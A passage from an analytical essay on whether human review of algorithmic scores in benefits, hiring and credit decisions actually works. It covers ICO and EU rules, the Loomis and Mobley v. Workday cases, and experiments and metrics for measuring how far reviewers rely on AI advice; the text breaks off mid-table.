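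The consultation on the draft closed in May 2026. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published that November, still refers to its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, a code of practice is not expected to take effect until 2027, and courts will have to take it into account. Ministers can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement. The five criteria are therefore the regulator's provisional reading of the law.

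Under the British rules, if the caseworker's involvement is meaningful, the decision falls outside Article 22C and the claimant loses that article's right to information about it. He has to get his reasons from benefits law and the general principles of fairness instead. The caseworker's involvement may well be worth more to him than the information, but he needs both. If the office wrongly believes that a token review is meaningful, he may get neither a real review nor the information.

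California's privacy regulator has written a shorter test for private businesses, which must comply from January 2027. A person counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the system's output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The second condition comes closest to requiring the reviewer to look at evidence. A caseworker who carefully studied the score and its explanation but never opened the payslips would probably not meet it.

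The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include those that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits. A formula as simple as the invented one may not count as AI under the Act. Where the Act applies, Article 14 requires suppliers to design a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output, and override or stop it. It contains much less on what those people must know about the individual case.

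Article 86 is more useful to the claimant. Someone who suffers a significant adverse decision based on such a system's output can ask the organisation for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies even if the decision is not solely automated, so the office can't avoid it by adding a caseworker. A law of July 2026 postponed the duties on high-risk systems of this kind, including those in Article 14, until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, and it is less clear whether the delay affects it.

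### Refused credit and a secret risk score

American lenders send reason codes to rejected applicants because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation require them to give specific reasons. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. If a lender uses both a score and a person's judgement, the reasons must come from the stage at which the application failed. If the benefits office followed that rule, a caseworker who stopped payment because of the score could not give the payslips as the reason.

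The CFPB told lenders in circulars from 2022 and 2023 that complex algorithms don't excuse them from giving specific and accurate reasons. It withdrew dozens of guidance documents in 2025, but the duty comes from the statute and the regulation, so it applies whatever the status of the circulars.

These notices still explain only the score. An applicant who reads "length of residence" learns which input hurt him and may be able to correct it, but he doesn't learn why someone who moved recently should pay more or go without a loan. That may be acceptable from a private lender risking its own money, but a public office has more to justify when it stops income that someone may be legally entitled to.

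The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted much less openness in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge who sentenced him to six years in prison referred to his high scores on COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. Its developer kept the method secret, and Loomis argued that this prevented him from challenging the scores' accuracy.

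The court ruled against him, noting that he could check his own questionnaire answers and the public records used in the score. It also accepted the trial judge's statement that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. For future cases, it required a written warning about the tool's limitations, including its secrecy and its reliance on group data. Judges may not let the score determine a sentence, and they must explain the other factors that independently support the sentence.

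The last condition is the most sensible part of the ruling, because it requires reasons that support the decision without the score. But it is weak protection if nobody can tell whether the score influenced the judge, and a judge's own assurance is poor evidence of that. Checking the inputs wasn't enough for Loomis either, since he couldn't find out how much each one counted. The secrecy would be easier to defend if an independent expert could have inspected the method for him in confidence, as a court or regulator can under the later European ruling.

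### Writing the claimant's letter

The caseworker has to write to the man whose claim scored 0.71, and what she can honestly tell him depends on what her screen shows. The last column of this table is based on the general standard that reasons must be intelligible and adequate, but a country's benefits law may require more.

| What she sees | What she could truthfully write | Is it an adequate reason to stop payment? |
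|---|---|---|
| The score | "Your claim scored above our threshold." | No. He has no fact or rule to dispute. |
| The score and its test record | "About 71 in 100 claims with your score contain an error." | No. It describes a group of claims. |
| An explanation of the score | "You moved, reported your income late and have three employers." | No. He can correct these facts, but they don't show that he was overpaid. |
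| The documents | "Your payslips come to £1,400 and you declared £900." | Not yet. She still has to connect the facts to a rule. |
| The documents and the relevant rule | "Because of that difference, the rules allow us to suspend payment while we recalculate." | Yes, if the facts are right and the rule covers them. |

The third row would meet much of the CJEU's requirement to explain an automated decision and would probably satisfy an American credit regulator, but it is not a reason to stop his payment. A benefits office that relied heavily on the score may therefore owe him both an account of how it used the score and a justification for stopping his money. She could add, for example, "A computer model selected your claim for review because you had recently moved, reported your income late and had three employers."

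The caseworker needs the formula's test record to judge how far to rely on the flag, but the claimant can do little with it. He needs to know which payslips the office read, how it calculated the £500 difference, when the suspension starts and how to challenge it. Both need access to the documents, but the office shouldn't copy the caseworker's screen into the claimant's letter.

Some offices worry that giving reasons will teach dishonest claimants how to avoid a flag. The reasons in the last row reveal almost nothing about the formula, since the claimant already knows what his payslips contain. Telling him "You would not have been flagged with fewer than three employers" reveals much more. An office that wants to protect its model therefore has a good argument for basing its reasons on the documents, but not for withholding them.

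DWP's practice of hiding the model from staff is harder to judge. An employee who works only from the documents is well placed to write the last two rows. But under the ICO's draft, a reviewer should understand the system's logic and limitations, and this employee doesn't know that a model referred the case. The criteria seem to be written for someone checking a machine's decision, while she is making her own. The office could address most of this concern by training staff in how the model works while still hiding which cases it selected. Someone else would then have to add the sentence about the model to the letter.

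When the claimant complains, the second official needs more information than the first one had. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), another part of the draft guidance, recommends that reviewers of an automated decision have all the relevant data and original facts the system used, and that they consider any new evidence from the person affected. It also calls for information about the particular decision rather than a repeat of the organisation's general privacy notice.

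If he sends the employer's letter about his holiday pay, the second official can compare it with the February declaration and restart his payments without revisiting whether the formula was right to flag him.

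## The view that case-by-case review is a weak safeguard

Sceptics about individual review expect few claimants to get mistakes corrected themselves, as the man with the holiday-pay letter did. Many people never challenge a decision, and those who do may go weeks without an income first. The sceptics also doubt that a caseworker who looks at the claim before the payment stops will catch many of the model's mistakes, whatever is on her screen. They think her involvement makes it easier for the office to keep using a bad model.

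### What oversight policies take for granted

The best-known version of this argument comes from Ben Green of the University of Michigan. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that are solely automated, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven ask for human involvement to be "meaningful". Green thinks they all assume that people can oversee algorithms, and he argues as follows:

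1. People mostly can't tell when an algorithm is wrong, so they don't provide the protection that the policies promise.
2. Because policymakers believe in this protection, they approve algorithms that they would otherwise have to improve or reject.
3. When one of these algorithms does harm, the blame goes to the person who was supposed to catch the mistake.

Restrictions on solely automated decisions are the easiest to dismiss, because an agency can avoid them by adding someone who clicks "approve". They also don't cover most of the systems people protest about, such as risk scores in criminal courts, where an official already makes the final decision.

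Giving officials discretion to override a score offers more protection, but Green thinks they often use it badly. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often depart from risk scores, usually to detain people whose scores supported release, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

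Policies that ask for meaningful involvement usually require authority, understanding and attention to all the relevant information, much as the ICO does. Judges already have the authority. Green cites experiments in which explanations failed to help people use predictions, or made them trust wrong ones more. Automation bias can keep people from weighing all the information, and it persists even when they have been trained and explicitly told to check. A risk score can also change what people think the decision is about. In simulated court cases, people who saw one gave risk more weight relative to other considerations. A caseworker who sees the probability of an error might similarly think less about whether the claimant can buy food next week.

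Green also borrows an old point about automation from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. An office buys a model because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to find its mistakes, which is often harder than making the prediction.

Green's evidence on the first step is uneven. A higher detention rate shows that judges departed from the tool, but not that they were wrong, since they have to consider things the score leaves out. The difference in how they treated Black and white defendants with the same score is much harder to excuse. Green himself notes an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of their tool's errors. The fact-checkers in the Google DeepMind experiment also improved on the model when they received only the sentences it was unsure about. The evidence therefore gives good reason not to assume that people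 can oversee algorithms, which is enough to support most of what Green proposes, but the claim that they can't is too strong.

### A reason to approve a bad model

Defenders of the tested score use much of the same research to argue that reviewers should override it less. Green concludes instead that if policymakers trust an algorithm only if people override it often, they should fix it or, if they can't, stop using it.

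Green's best example is the *Loomis* case, in which Wisconsin's highest court let judges consult a secret risk score as long as it didn't determine the sentence. Green argues that there is no reason to use the score if it may only accompany sentences that judges would have passed anyway, because it can improve sentences only by changing some of them. The court was worried about the tool's accuracy and about due process, but a judge's discretion solves neither problem. Green thinks the court should have examined the tool more closely instead of relying on that discretion.

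According to Green, Austria's employment service promoted its job-seeker algorithm as objective and precise, but called it just a "second opinion" when critics pointed out its limits.

The benefits formula makes too many mistakes to decide whose income to stop, but the office can reasonably use it to choose which files to open, because flagged claims are far more likely than average to contain an error. "Fix it or stop using it" is therefore too simple a rule for a model that only chooses files. Green's worry applies again as soon as a caseworker starts treating a flag as proof of an error.

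### Blaming the person at the screen

Detroit police arrested a Black man because a facial recognition system had wrongly matched him to a suspect. Green reports that all three companies behind the system blamed the officers, as did the police chief, who cited sloppy investigative work. The detective and the commanding officer were disciplined, although the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

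If 96 out of 100 matches were false, even excellent detectives would not be much protection. Detectives who spotted nine in ten of the false matches and accepted all the true ones would still pursue about ten innocent people for every four correct matches. The people who bought the system and decided how officers would use it were the ones who could have prevented this.

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in the detective's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator protects the organisation and its suppliers by taking the blame, even though she had little power to prevent the failure. A caseworker would be in this position if her name was on the decision letter but she had 30 files waiting and needed a manager's permission to override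 a flag.

Organisations can also blame the software. *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants* (Montgomery, 2026) gives the example of Air Canada, which told a tribunal in 2024 that its chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own statements. The chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement fare after booking. The tribunal held the airline responsible. Montgomery argues that "the system did it" and "a person decided" serve the same purpose, and that institutions choose whichever account is less damaging to them.

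### Who rejected Derek Mobley?

Derek Mobley says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that use screening tools from Workday, an American supplier of recruitment software, and that all of them rejected him. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected within the hour. In 2023 he sued Workday, rather than the employers, for discrimination by race, age and disability. Workday denies the claims and says that people make the decisions. Its spokesperson told HR Dive that its tools "don't make hiring decisions" and that customers keep full control of their hiring.

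In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let Mobley's federal claims go ahead. American discrimination law applies to employers and "any agent" of an employer. Lin held that a company can be liable as an agent if employers have delegated one of their traditional functions to it, such as rejecting applicants, whether a person or a program does the rejecting.

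Lin had put a hypothetical to Workday at the hearing. A supplier secretly builds a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and employers use it without knowing that it does this. Workday's lawyer accepted that the employers would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin reasoned that if the supplier wasn't liable either, nobody would be.

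Under the order, a supplier may be liable even when a recruiter makes the final decision. Lin relied on the allegation that Workday's software takes part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than just applying employers' criteria. She did not accept that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley hadn't shown that it finds workers for employers.

In June 2026 the judge also allowed claims under California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, explain that Workday's liability under that law would be direct and would not depend on whether its customers were liable. She threw out one plaintiff's race claim and a claim about Workday's hiring of its own staff because the plaintiffs had added them without permission. According to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she refused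 in July to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling on the age claims.

When deciding which claims can proceed, the judge has to treat the plaintiffs' allegations as true, so these rulings don't establish that the tools discriminated or that no recruiter read Mobley's applications. A rejection sent in the middle of the night suggests that nobody read the application, but a recruiter's name on a rejection sent at three in the afternoon wouldn't be much evidence that the recruiter had read it.

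### Answers that a manager only glanced at

The ICO examined human review of hiring scores at about 30 employers and published its findings in March 2026. Most of the employers thought their tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers saw the scores on a dashboard and picked the candidates themselves. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that the evidence suggested the decisions were, in practice, solely automated. The ICO frequently saw signs that managers were unlikely to review the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates.

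In one case study, a manager could see each candidate's answers and a red, amber or green score. She had been trained to review everyone, but she concentrated on the greens, looked at some of the ambers, and only glanced at the reds before clicking the button to reject them. The ICO concluded that the rejections of the reds were solely automated.

This is a problem for anyone who hopes that showing reviewers the right information will make review work. The manager could already see the candidate's own words next to the score, as supporters of evidence recommend, but she used the score to decide whose words to read. The candidates who most needed a second opinion were therefore the least likely to get one, while successful candidates in the same competition had their answers properly weighed.

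Her habit might still be a sensible use of time. If only one red candidate in 200 were worth interviewing, few employers would pay her to read the other 199. If it were one in ten, she would be rejecting good applicants every day. Nobody can tell from the dashboard which is true. To find out, the employer would need to have someone read the full answers of a random sample of red candidates, with the colours removed.

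The ICO lets employers either make human involvement meaningful for every candidate or accept that the decisions are automated and provide the legal safeguards that apply to automated decisions. Employers who take the second option are at least honest about what happens to candidates rated red. The ICO cites a survey by the background-checking firm Zinc in which 37 per cent of 1,000 British personnel and recruitment staff said they automated rejections entirely.

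### Making the agency prove it

Green wants agencies to show that a system and its human review work before adopting them. He doesn't want the algorithm to decide alone.

Under Green's proposal, an agency would first have to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm. Green would rule out some uses, including police facial recognition. For the rest, he asks how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. An agency could largely automate a decision that needs little discretion if the algorithm is well tested, but it should leave a decision that needs a lot of discretion entirely to people if the algorithm is poor. In the mixed cases, people should decide alone unless research shows that the algorithm helps them.

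In the benefits office, checking whether payslips match a declaration takes little discretion, but deciding whether a hospital stay excuses a late form takes a lot. Green's test could therefore permit the office to automate the check but not the decision to suspend benefits.

If people are going to work with the algorithm, the agency must also test how well the two perform together. Green suggests starting with cheap experiments on members of the public, then testing the staff who would use the system, and monitoring them after it goes live. The agency would publish its report, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already does something similar for surveillance technology, which city departments can't use until the city council has discussed a public report and voted.

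One drawback of this is delay. While the agency runs its experiments, caseworkers go on making decisions without the model, and nobody has asked them to prove that those decisions are any good. If the model would have helped, claimants lose out in the meantime. Green can reply that a bad model affects everyone who claims, while a bad caseworker affects a few hundred people. Still, the tests should use the office's current decisions, mistakes included, as the baseline.

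A different reply comes from the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price in *Humans in the Loop* (2023). They agree that lawmakers often add a person without thinking about what she can do, but they point out that catching errors is only one of the reasons for having her there. She might also:

- stop the system when it breaks down;
- give reasons for the decision;
- treat the person affected with respect;
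- slow the process down;
- be someone who can be held to account.

A caseworker who is no better than the formula at spotting errors could still notice that it has flagged every claimant in one town. She could also call a claimant before his rent money stops. And if each suspension needs her signature, the office can't suspend 10,000 people's payments overnight.

The reply is right that a test of error-catching doesn't measure everything review is for, but that is no defense for an office that has told the public its caseworkers catch errors. The other purposes also need testing, and some require powers that reviewers often lack. A caseworker can't act as an emergency stop if only the supplier can switch the model off. Making her accountable without giving her authority creates what Elish called a "moral crumple zone", where she takes the blame for failures she had little control over.

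### Why agreement and accuracy are poor measures

Suppose the office buys a much better model, whose flags are right 95 times in 100, and gives the same 1,000 flagged claims to four caseworkers. Of these claims, 950 contain an error and 50 are correct.

| Caseworker | Wrong flags overridden (of 50) | Right flags overridden (of 950) | Agreement with the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 100% | 95.0% |
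| B | 30 | 10 | 96% | 97.0% |
| C | 2 | 38 | 96% | 91.4% |
| D | 40 | 41 | 92% | 94.9% |

Reviewer A approves all of the model's outputs without reading them and is 95 per cent accurate. B and C agree with the model equally often, but B prevents 30 wrongful suspensions, while C's overrides are no better than random. D prevents the most wrongful suspensions but is slightly less accurate than A.

Researchers still rely heavily on these two measures. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people follow AI advice when they should. Sixteen reported accuracy and eight reported how often people agreed with the AI. (Only two of the 22 used people with relevant expertise, so most of this research says little about professionals.)

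A better report gives two error rates. The overreliance rate is the share of wrong flags that a caseworker follows, and the underreliance rate is the share of right flags that she overrides. B's rates are 40 per cent and 1 per cent. A's are 100 per cent and zero, which shows that her review has no effect.

These rates don't show whether the score changed anyone's mind. To find that out, the office can ask the caseworker to record her own view before she sees the score, as 20 of the 22 experiments did. It can then calculate two measures from the stricter scheme of Schemmer and colleagues:

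relative AI reliance = cases where she switched to the right answer / cases where she was first wrong and the model was right

relative self-reliance = cases where she kept the right answer / cases where she was first right and the model was wrong

Suppose a caseworker's first judgment was wrong on 40 claims where the model was right, and she switched to the model's answer on 30 of them. Her relative AI reliance is 75 per cent. On another 20 claims, her first judgment was right and the model was wrong. She kept her answer on only 8 of these, so her relative self-reliance is 40 per cent. She corrects most of her errors when the model is right but gives up correct judgments too easily, so the office should work on her confidence in disagreeing with it.

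Both measures exclude claims where the reviewer's initial answer matched the model's wrong one. That makes sense in a study of influence, because the model didn't cause her mistake. But the claimant still loses his income, so an office should also report the overall error rates.

### Skill and willingness to override

Caseworkers B and D look very different in the table, which raises the question of which one is better at spotting wrong flags. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals in noise, separates this skill from a person's general willingness to say they see a signal.

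Here the signal is a wrong flag. A hit is an override of a wrong flag, and a false alarm is an override of a right one. The measure of skill, known as d′ ("d-prime"), is:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. B's hit rate is 60 per cent, which gives 0.25, and her false alarm rate is about 1 per cent, which gives −2.31. Her d′ is the difference, 2.56. D's rates are 80 per cent and 4.3 per cent, and her d′ is also 2.56. C's rates are both 4 per cent, so her d′ is zero.

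B and D are equally good at telling wrong flags from right ones, but D overrides flags on weaker evidence. Compared with B, she prevents the suspension of 10 more correct claims and keeps paying 31 more that contain errors. Her policy is better only if a wrongful suspension is more than 3.1 times as bad as a wrong payment. The office should decide how to weigh these two errors for all reviewers. Retraining D to spot errors better would not address her difference from B, whereas C needs either training or better information.

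The formula assumes that the evidence for each kind of flag follows a normal curve with the same spread, which may not be true of benefit claims. It also can't score A, because she never overrides a flag, so her decisions don't show whether she could have spotted the wrong ones.

### Planting wrong scores

All these measures require someone to know which flags were wrong. An office can arrange this by seeding the ordinary workload with cases whose answers are known. It takes old claims that a separate team has thoroughly investigated, gives some of the correct claims a false flag, and sees whether caseworkers notice. The ICO's *Human review*, part of the regulator's audit toolkit, lists a version of this as an option called "mystery shopping", in which reviewers receive deliberately misleading information. Under the same guidance, organisations should log every override and the reasons for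 it.

Suppose caseworkers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, or 60 per cent. With so few cases, luck matters a lot. The Wilson formula, a standard way to calculate a 95 per cent confidence interval for a proportion, is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 0.6, n is 50 and z is fixed at 1.96. The caseworkers' true catch rate for such errors could therefore be anywhere from about 46 to 72 per cent. At the original formula's error rate of 29 wrong flags per 100, between 8 and 16 of those 29 people would still wrongly lose their payments. To narrow the interval to about 5 points either side, the office would need roughly 370 planted errors.

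The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the formula treats the 50 cases as independent. If ten caseworkers review five cases each and two of the caseworkers are very poor reviewers, the result depends partly on who was working that week.

The office also has to include correct flags in the test, or caseworkers could catch every planted error by overriding everything. A careful person should be able to find each planted error in the file, since missing an undetectable one isn't evidence of poor review. The planted errors should also resemble the model's real mistakes. A payslip with someone else's name on it is easier to spot than an agency that looks like three employers. If planted errors are much more obvious or more frequent than real ones, the test will make the review look better than it is. Someone also has to intercept the decisions so that no claimant loses money because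 of the test.

### Reviewers who get used to the score

A caseworker who checks every flag in her first week may have stopped by her sixth month. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with such changes in behaviour. They propose measuring four effects. With invented numbers, suppose that in month six caseworkers decide this many claims correctly out of 100:

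- 75 if they have never seen the score;
- 80 if they see it that month for the first time;
- 73 if they have seen it from the start;
- 70 if they saw it for five months and then lost it.

The immediate effect of the score is +5 (80 − 75), and the habituation effect, the change as people get used to it, is −7 (73 − 80). These add up to the global effect of −2, the difference between having the score throughout and never having it. The skilling effect, the change in people's unaided judgement after long use, is −5 (70 − 75). An office that ran a one-week trial would buy the model because it would see only the immediate effect.

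Wang and Baiocchi propose a method and test it with simulations, so their work doesn't show that real reviewers get worse. Habituation could also help, if people gradually learn when to trust the score. They argue that common trial designs can't measure whether habituation helps or hurts. Many trials show the same person the score on some cases and hide it on others, but if using the score has changed how she works, her unaided decisions are no longer a fair comparison. In their design, some people see the score throughout, others never see it, and the rest start or stop seeing it at different times.

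This takes a lot of caseworkers, because each group has to be large enough to give a clear result. A small office could instead repeat its seeding test every three months. With 50 planted errors in each test, a fall in the share caught from 60 to 40 per cent would be only just large enough to distinguish from chance. Without a comparison group, the office also couldn't tell whether the caseworkers had grown used to the score or had more files to get through.

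## Do explanations help reviewers catch wrong scores?

An office that plants wrong flags in its caseload could use them to test whether explanations help reviewers catch errors, a point on which the five views disagree. It could show half its caseworkers only the score and the other half the score with an explanation, then compare how many wrong flags each group catches. Researchers have run many experiments like this, but mostly with house prices, reviews and puzzles rather than benefit claims.

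People who want the score explained expect the second half to catch more errors, because a caseworker who knows what produced a score can see where it went wrong. Defenders of the tested score also expect more overrides, but mostly of flags that were right. Supporters of evidence think an explanation helps only if it lets the caseworker check the answer, and sceptics about case-by-case review expect caseworkers to miss many wrong flags on either screen. The result matters little to those who think the claimant is owed reasons, since the office has to justify its decision to him whether or not explanations help caseworkers spot errors.

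### What the experiments need to compare

Many studies compare people who had a model's predictions and explanations with people who had neither. If the first group does better, the predictions alone could account for all of the improvement. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists several studies with a related problem, in which the model alone was more accurate than the people it helped. In one, people identifying fake hotel reviews were right 51.1 per cent of the time on their own and 74.6 per cent with the model's help, which included explanations, but the model alone was right 87.0 per cent of the time.

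To find out what an explanation adds, a researcher has to compare predictions shown with and without it, and separate the results for correct and incorrect predictions. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* describes a pilot study in which participants saw only correct advice, so anything that made them agree more often would have raised their accuracy.

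The benefits office shows why overall accuracy isn't enough. Its caseworker overrides 20 of every 100 flags, 14 of them correctly, and gets 79 claims right. Suppose an explanation makes her more trusting, so that she drops half of her good overrides and half of her bad ones. She now gets 75 right. If her colleague, who picks 20 overrides at random, also dropped half, he would go from about 63 right to about 67. The explanation would look harmful in a trial of the first caseworker and helpful in a trial of the second, though neither has learned anything about any claim.

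### A flat with three bathrooms

In one of the first large tests, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), 3,800 people recruited online across four experiments estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Within each experiment, everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some people saw the model's formula. The simplest version of the formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

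People who saw this simple formula were better at guessing what the model would predict, so they had understood it. But seeing the formula didn't make them follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, where they would have done better to copy its predictions.

To test whether people would catch an error, the researchers used an imaginary one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The formula added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, which is far too much for such a small apartment, and anyone who saw the formula could work this out. Yet people who saw the formula stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people who saw only the prediction. The researchers got the same result when they repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high.

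The imaginary apartment had no true price, but the first two experiments also included a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms, whose price the model overestimated. People who saw the formula made larger errors in pricing this apartment than those who saw only the prediction. People with no model did better, on average, than people who had one.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. In their fourth experiment, some participants saw a red message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The message moved their estimates further from the bad prediction, and showing them the formula no longer made a detectable difference. Showing the formula also did no detectable harm in the third experiment, where participants priced every apartment before they saw the model.

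The benefits screen's warning about self-employed claimants is of this kind. The apartment results suggest that such a warning could help a caseworker catch a bad score more than seeing the formula's weights would.

### Beer reviews and law-school questions

Bansal and colleagues wanted people and the model to be able to correct each other, so they chose tasks and examples on which both were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants either judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or answered questions from the American law-school admission test (LSAT). Everyone who had help from the model saw its recommendation and confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which highlighted influential phrases in a review or gave a short argument for an answer. The researchers paid a bonus for high accuracy, but in the review tasks participants could not earn all of it by simply copying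 the model.

On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the model was right 84 per cent of the time. People who saw the model's recommendation and confidence were right 89 per cent of the time, which is better than either alone. People who also saw highlighted phrases were right 88 per cent of the time. Explanations did not significantly improve overall accuracy on any of the three tasks, even when a person had written them.

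On the beer reviews and the law-school questions, seeing an explanation of the recommended answer made people agree with the model more, which defenders of the tested score wouldn't predict. As a result, people did better when the model was right and worse when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

For the book reviews, by contrast, explanations improved performance by 5 per cent when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues noticed that most of the model's mistakes there were on reviews that most people judged correctly on their own. They suggest that participants who had seen the model make obvious mistakes may have learned to rely on it less.

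### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, offer a more general account. They think overreliance is partly a choice about effort. A reviewer can accept the model's answer without effort, do the whole task herself, or check the answer. She will tend to check only when it takes little effort compared with what she stands to gain.

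On this account, earlier experiments found little benefit because their explanations didn't save any work. Checking a written explanation of a reading-comprehension answer takes about as much reading as answering the question yourself. If the explanation for a meal's calorie estimate is a list of estimates for each ingredient, you still have to judge every ingredient.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested whether explanations reduce overreliance on AI in five studies with 731 people, who solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, people followed the AI's wrong answers equally often with and without an explanation. On harder mazes, which took much more effort to solve alone, explanations made people follow wrong answers less often, and the effect was larger when the explanation was easier to understand. People also relied less on wrong answers when they could earn more for a correct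 one, and they placed a higher monetary value on explanations that were easy to understand or that came with harder mazes.

In the benefits office, suppose again that 10 of every 100 flagged claims were flagged only because a record is wrong. If the caseworker needs six minutes to look up all three inputs, she spends 600 minutes on 100 claims and prevents 10 wrongful stops, or an hour for each. An explanation that listed the three weights would not shorten the check. One that showed each input next to the record it came from, with the company numbers of the three employers and the date on the tenancy agreement, might shorten it to one minute, or ten minutes for each wrongful stop prevented. A caseworker who thinks preventing a wrongful stop is worth half an hour of her time would check the inputs if she had the second explanation, but not if she had the first.

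The same arithmetic makes checking harder to justify in good offices. If only one flagged claim in 100 had a wrong record, even one-minute checks would take 100 minutes for each wrongful stop prevented. A busy caseworker might sensibly give up checking, and nobody would then look for the error in that one claimant's record.

### Explanations written by language models

Recent experiments have tested rationales that language models write. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. GPT-4's verdict was right in 80 per cent of the cases they saw. Each person judged some cases with the verdict alone and others with a written rationale, highlighted phrases, or both.

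The written rationales significantly increased overreliance and reduced underreliance, while highlighting had no clear effect on either. Neither rationales nor highlighting significantly changed overall accuracy. Tutors took about 10 seconds per case with a rationale and 6 with the verdict alone, so they were probably reading the rationales.

Overall accuracy can rise even as reviewers catch fewer of the AI's errors. When tutors saw a rationale as well as GPT-4's verdict, their overall accuracy rose from 70.3 to 72.6 per cent, but their accuracy on the cases where GPT-4 was wrong fell from 34 to 25 per cent. GPT-4 didn't cause all of these mistakes, since tutors without AI help also got about half of those cases wrong.

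*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, April 2026) measured what each part of an AI's help added by showing it to 27 students in stages. In each visual puzzle, the students had to work out the missing panel in a pattern. They answered alone, again after seeing the AI's choice, and a third time after seeing either a written rationale from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heat map of the parts of the image that had influenced another model.

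The students' accuracy rose from 37.0 per cent to 49.8 per cent when they saw the AI's choice, then stayed about the same, at 48.8 per cent, when they saw the explanation. Their confidence, on a five-point scale, barely changed when they saw the AI's choice (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation, so the explanations made them more confident without making their answers more accurate.

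In a third trial, from November 2026, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*) asked 240 German-speaking adults with experience of buying or evaluating used cars whether the asking price in an advertisement was reasonable. GPT-5.1 gave advice that was right 75 per cent of the time, and half the participants also saw its rationale. In another comparison, half saw its separate judgements of the photographs and the technical details as well as its overall verdict.

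Rationales raised the share of correct decisions, which the paper calls appropriate reliance, by 2.1 percentage points for people who saw only the overall verdict and by 3.8 points for those who also saw the separate judgments. The combined effect only just passed the paper's one-sided test of significance. All of the gain came from cases where the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0 per cent of the time without a rationale and 37.7 per cent with one. That drop could easily be chance, and the confidence interval also includes an increase of about 4 points.

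The result is similar for the skill measure d′, which is about 0.27 without rationales and 0.35 with them, a difference well within chance. Both values are very low compared with the 2.56 scored by the two good caseworkers in the earlier example.

Showing the separate judgments had a worse effect. When GPT-5.1's judgments of the photographs and the technical details matched, people who could see both overrode wrong advice 25.0 per cent of the time, compared with 37.5 per cent for those who couldn't. Those who saw the match took it as confirmation, although the researchers had chosen the advertisements so that GPT-5.1 was no more accurate when its judgments matched. Seeing the judgments conflict might have served as a warning, but it made no difference.

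### One task where rationales helped

Cohen and colleagues also ran the experiment that most strongly supports explanations. They gave 80 students ten law-school questions each, along with ChatGPT-5's answers, six of which were right and four wrong. Twenty students saw only the answers, and 20 also saw the model's rationales. The table compares the results with those of the other studies, showing the percentage of correct decisions with the AI's answer alone and then with a written rationale added. The row for visual puzzles combines rationales and heat maps.

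| Task and reviewers | AI wrong: answer alone | AI wrong: with explanation | AI right: answer alone | AI right: with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors' praise, trained tutors (Chen and colleagues) | 34.0 | 25.0 | 79.4 | 84.4 |
| Tutors' praise, people recruited online (Chen and colleagues) | 24.5 | 20.3 | 86.6 | 88.5 |
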